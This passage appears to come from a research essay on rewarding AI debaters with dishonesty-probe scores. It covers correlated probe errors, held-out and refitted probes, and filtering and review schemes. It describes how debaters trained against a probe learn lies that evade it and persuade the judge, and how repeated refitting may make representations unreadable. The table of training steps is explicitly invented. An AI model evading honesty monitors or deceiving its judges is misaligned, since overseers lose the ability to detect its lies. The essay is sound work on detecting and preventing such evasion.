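| 0.39 | 45 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 | 0 |

The held-out probe has the same accuracy in every row before training, but afterwards it catches nine lies in ten in the first row and none in the last. Even the middle rows may be too optimistic, because training favours the missed lies that best persuade the judge, and those may also be the hardest for other probes to catch.

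Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for probes on debaters, but language-model judges give some idea of what to expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how many independent judges a panel of J is worth:

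J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Training the same judge again with a different random seed adds little independent evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that two such judges had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models and between models with the same developer or architecture. Probes on one debater all read the same network, so I expect their errors to be at least as correlated as those of separate models.

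The angle between two probes' weights is a poor guide to whether the probes will fail together. The ten probes in Wehner and Fritz's experiment had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, which they take as a sign that the probes are less likely to do so. But if two activations always have the same value, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have perpendicular weights and make identical mistakes.

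Agreement among probes can't rule out a shared mistake either. If every probe scores quotations 0.3 too high, the readings are the same as if quotations were that much more honest. Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this and conclude that finding a shared error requires outside evidence or additional assumptions. For a debate, the outside evidence could come from a person who has read the story. A developer should therefore choose held-out probes that share few missed lies with the training probe, as counted on labelled examples. Sensible candidates include probes trained on different kinds of lie, probes read at different layers, and a probe that scores a supplied answer to a question about the debater's conduct.

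Holding out a probe may also work less well when the debaters are trained with a policy gradient. A commenter on Nanda's post guesses that reinforcement learning would defeat many probes at once, whereas backpropagating through one probe would mostly break that probe. This is plausible because a policy gradient mainly changes what the debaters write, and every probe reads activations from the same text.

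### Should the developer refit the probe during training?

Refitting the probe during training is the most disputed safeguard. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda worries that refitting it every 100 steps or so may produce representations that no probe can easily read. Training against a frozen probe gives the model an incentive to evade only that probe, so the developer can probably train a new one that works afterwards. But Nanda also says refitting would probably make the training more effective.

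A commenter objected that this doesn't follow. If the model has moved its representation once and a new linear probe could find it, a new probe could probably find it after the next move too, so continuing is no riskier than starting was. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable" and will eventually destroy it. Both could be right. If each update had a constant 2% chance of moving the representation beyond a linear probe's reach, no update would be riskier than the one before, but the chance that it had happened at least once would be 64% after 50 updates.

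Libon and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, by backpropagating through dishonesty probes and updating the probes after every step. They then pressured the model to contradict beliefs it had stated. Training raised its honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. A linear probe trained from scratch afterwards still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on examples like those used to fit the original probes. In their harmfulness experiments, updated probes reduced harmful answers far more than frozen ones.

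These results count against the strongest form of Nanda's worry, but they don't refute it. The honesty training lasted only 30 steps of 16 prompts each, and Nanda predicts that the damage will come eventually. On the pressure prompts themselves, a linear probe's AUROC was a mediocre 0.73 before training and slightly lower afterward (0.72 and 0.69 for the two models tested). Libon and colleagues also selected the checkpoint with the highest honesty score, which probably inflates the 0.75. In the harmfulness experiments, some later layers became harder to read when they retrained the probe from scratch after every step instead of updating it, which is a small sign of the damage Nanda fears.

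In at least one other experiment, periodically refitting the probe had little effect on how honest the models became. The results may differ because the teams used the probe differently. Backpropagating through a probe damages it faster than optimizing against it with a policy gradient does, so refitting has more damage to repair.

A refit probe's accuracy is also limited by its labels. Libon and colleagues reused the same labelled text for each refit, so the probe wasn't trained on lies the debater had invented since the text was labelled.

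Introducing a new probe also creates a practical problem because it changes the reward in the middle of training. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a system that uses internal attention signals to reward several cooperating agents. Its developers froze the scoring model so that the reward stayed the same while the agents learned, and left adaptive updates to future work.

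For a debater trained with a policy gradient, the cautious choice is to keep the reward probe frozen on a frozen reader, where drift can't affect it, and refit other probes only to inspect the debater. Developers can refit these other probes as often as they like without adding the pressure that Nanda describes, because these probes never affect the reward.

### Using internals without rewarding a score

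A developer can use the probe to filter the training data instead. Suppose, as earlier, that 90% of the debater's arguments are honest, 9% are caught lies and 1% are missed lies. Removing every flagged argument and training the debater to imitate the rest would reduce lying from 10% to about 1.1%. The ratio of missed lies to honest arguments wouldn't change, because the filter keeps both. The ratio would rise if the developer also kept only winning arguments and missed lies won more often than honest arguments. If missed lies win 75% of the time and honest arguments 50%, each round of filtering and retraining multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and missed lies outnumber honest arguments after 12 rounds. This is consistent with Wong and colleagues' runs, in which some models still learned to cheat when the team discarded flagged solutions.

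Another option is to change the activations directly during training. Steering adds a multiple of some direction to them, and ablation removes a direction from them. In the two-number example, the honest average was (3, 1), the dishonest average was (1, 3), and the probe's direction was (2, −2). Removing that direction moves both averages to (2, 2), so later layers can no longer use it to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. Nanda says ablating unwanted concepts during training "seems to somewhat work" for controlling what a model generalises from its data.

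Removing a direction from the debater's activations during training gives the debater no score to raise, but Nanda warns that gradient descent may still find a way around any intervention made during training. Removing the truth direction could also hurt Alice as much as Bob, because she needs to distinguish true from false to argue well. A direction for flattering the judge would be a better target, if the developer could find one. Nobody appears to have tried this on debaters.

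Another option is to use the probe only to select debates for human review. Cundy and Gleave's formulas show when this is worthwhile. Suppose that 1% of 120,000 speeches contain a lie, and the probe catches 80% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. It would flag 2,148 speeches, including 960 of the 1,200 that contain a lie. Checking the same number at random would find about 21. The probe has much less advantage over random checks when half the speeches contain a lie, as in Cundy and Gleave's data.

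If the reviewers' verdicts then set the reward, the debater still gains by avoiding review, but random checks can reduce that gain. Suppose the rewards are again 2 for a missed lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a caught lie, and that reviewers never miss a lie. A lie that always gets past the probe then earns less on average than the truth only if reviewers also check more than a third of unflagged speeches at random. Raising the penalty for a caught lie from 1 to 10 lowers that share to about 8%.

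Prasad and colleagues suggest instead calling in a more expensive checker when the probe is uncertain. This would have caught the many lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiment that scored just under the threshold, but it would miss a lie that the probe confidently scores as honest. Prasad and colleagues' own monitoring probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations with corrections inserted as the model wrote, so a review system built on such probes would also need random checks.

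### An experiment on debaters

Existing methods are enough to train debaters against a probe-based judge and measure what happens. The questions could come from stories that the debaters have read and the judge hasn't, as in Michael and colleagues' debates. Each question has a known answer, and labellers who have read the story can check each supporting claim. The developer would keep some stories for measurement only.

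True honesty would be the share of speeches in which no claim contradicts the story. When the organisers assign sides, this measure should leave out the assigned answer, or Bob would count as dishonest in every speech. When debaters choose their sides, it should include the answer.

One probe would affect the reward. At least three others, chosen because they share few misses with the training probe, would stay out of training. Before training starts, the developer would fix their weights and choose their layers using only the untrained model, as Bottman and Oblomkov did. At each checkpoint, the developer would also fit a new probe on part of a labelled set of speeches and test it on the rest. Bottman and Oblomkov used 800 examples and fitted the probe on 70% of them.

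The comparison needs four versions of the reward:

| Version | What sets the reward | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The verdict alone | Drift and dishonesty that arise without a probe |
| Own activations | The verdict plus a frozen probe on the debater | The full effect of rewarding the probe's score |
| Frozen reader | The verdict plus a frozen probe on the original model | Evasion through words alone |
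| Refit | The verdict plus a probe refitted during training | Whether refitting helps or makes the debater harder to read |

The judge would see only the speeches, so that the probe affects the reward only through the formula. Running each version with assigned and with chosen sides makes eight conditions. Three runs of each would be too few. If 30% of runs in some condition end in evasion, a set of three runs will include no evasion about a third of the time, but a set of ten will include none only 3% of the time.

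The developer also has to confirm that training changed the debaters. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a preliminary test on models trained by reinforcement learning, whose activations were almost identical to those of the original models (an average cosine of at least 0.9998). The original probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002, but because the activations had barely changed, the test couldn't show whether a probe still works after they do. The main analysis excludes those models for this reason.

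### The pattern that should stop a run

For each run, the developer would plot the probe scores, the judge's accuracy and true honesty against training steps. The invented figures below show a run that the developer should stop. A higher probe score means that the probe rates the debater as more honest.

| Step | Training probe's score | Average held-out score | Judge's accuracy | True honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
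| 0 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 78% | 86% |
| 400 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 77% | 85% |
| 600 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 71% | 76% |
| 800 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 63% | 64% |

Up to step 200, all four measures improve, as the developer wants. At step 400, the training probe's score is still rising, but the held-out probes' scores have nearly stopped. This is a reason to label more speeches, although the held-out probes may just be less sensitive. From step 600, the training probe's score continues to rise even though the labellers find the speeches less honest.

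A workable rule is to stop training when true honesty is at least 6 percentage points below its earlier peak at two checkpoints in a row, while the training probe's score is no lower than at that peak. With 400 labelled speeches per checkpoint and honesty near 80%, a 6-point gap is about twice the standard error of the difference. The rule would stop this run at step 800, and the developer would go back to the checkpoint from step 200. Checking more often would stop the run sooner.

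The rule relies on labelled honesty because the held-out probes may share the training probe's blind spots. Their scores would then have kept rising too, and the first four columns could have looked fine except for the judge's accuracy. Accuracy alone isn't enough either, because it can fall when a debater learns to mislead the judge with true statements, and it can stay steady while Alice wins with invented evidence for the right answer. If honesty falls just as far in the control runs, rewarding the probe's score probably isn't the cause, though the run should still stop.

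After stopping training, the developer will want to change something and try again. Repeated attempts gradually turn the held-out probes and the measurement stories into training targets, so one held-out probe and one set of stories should stay unused until the developer has chosen a final debater.
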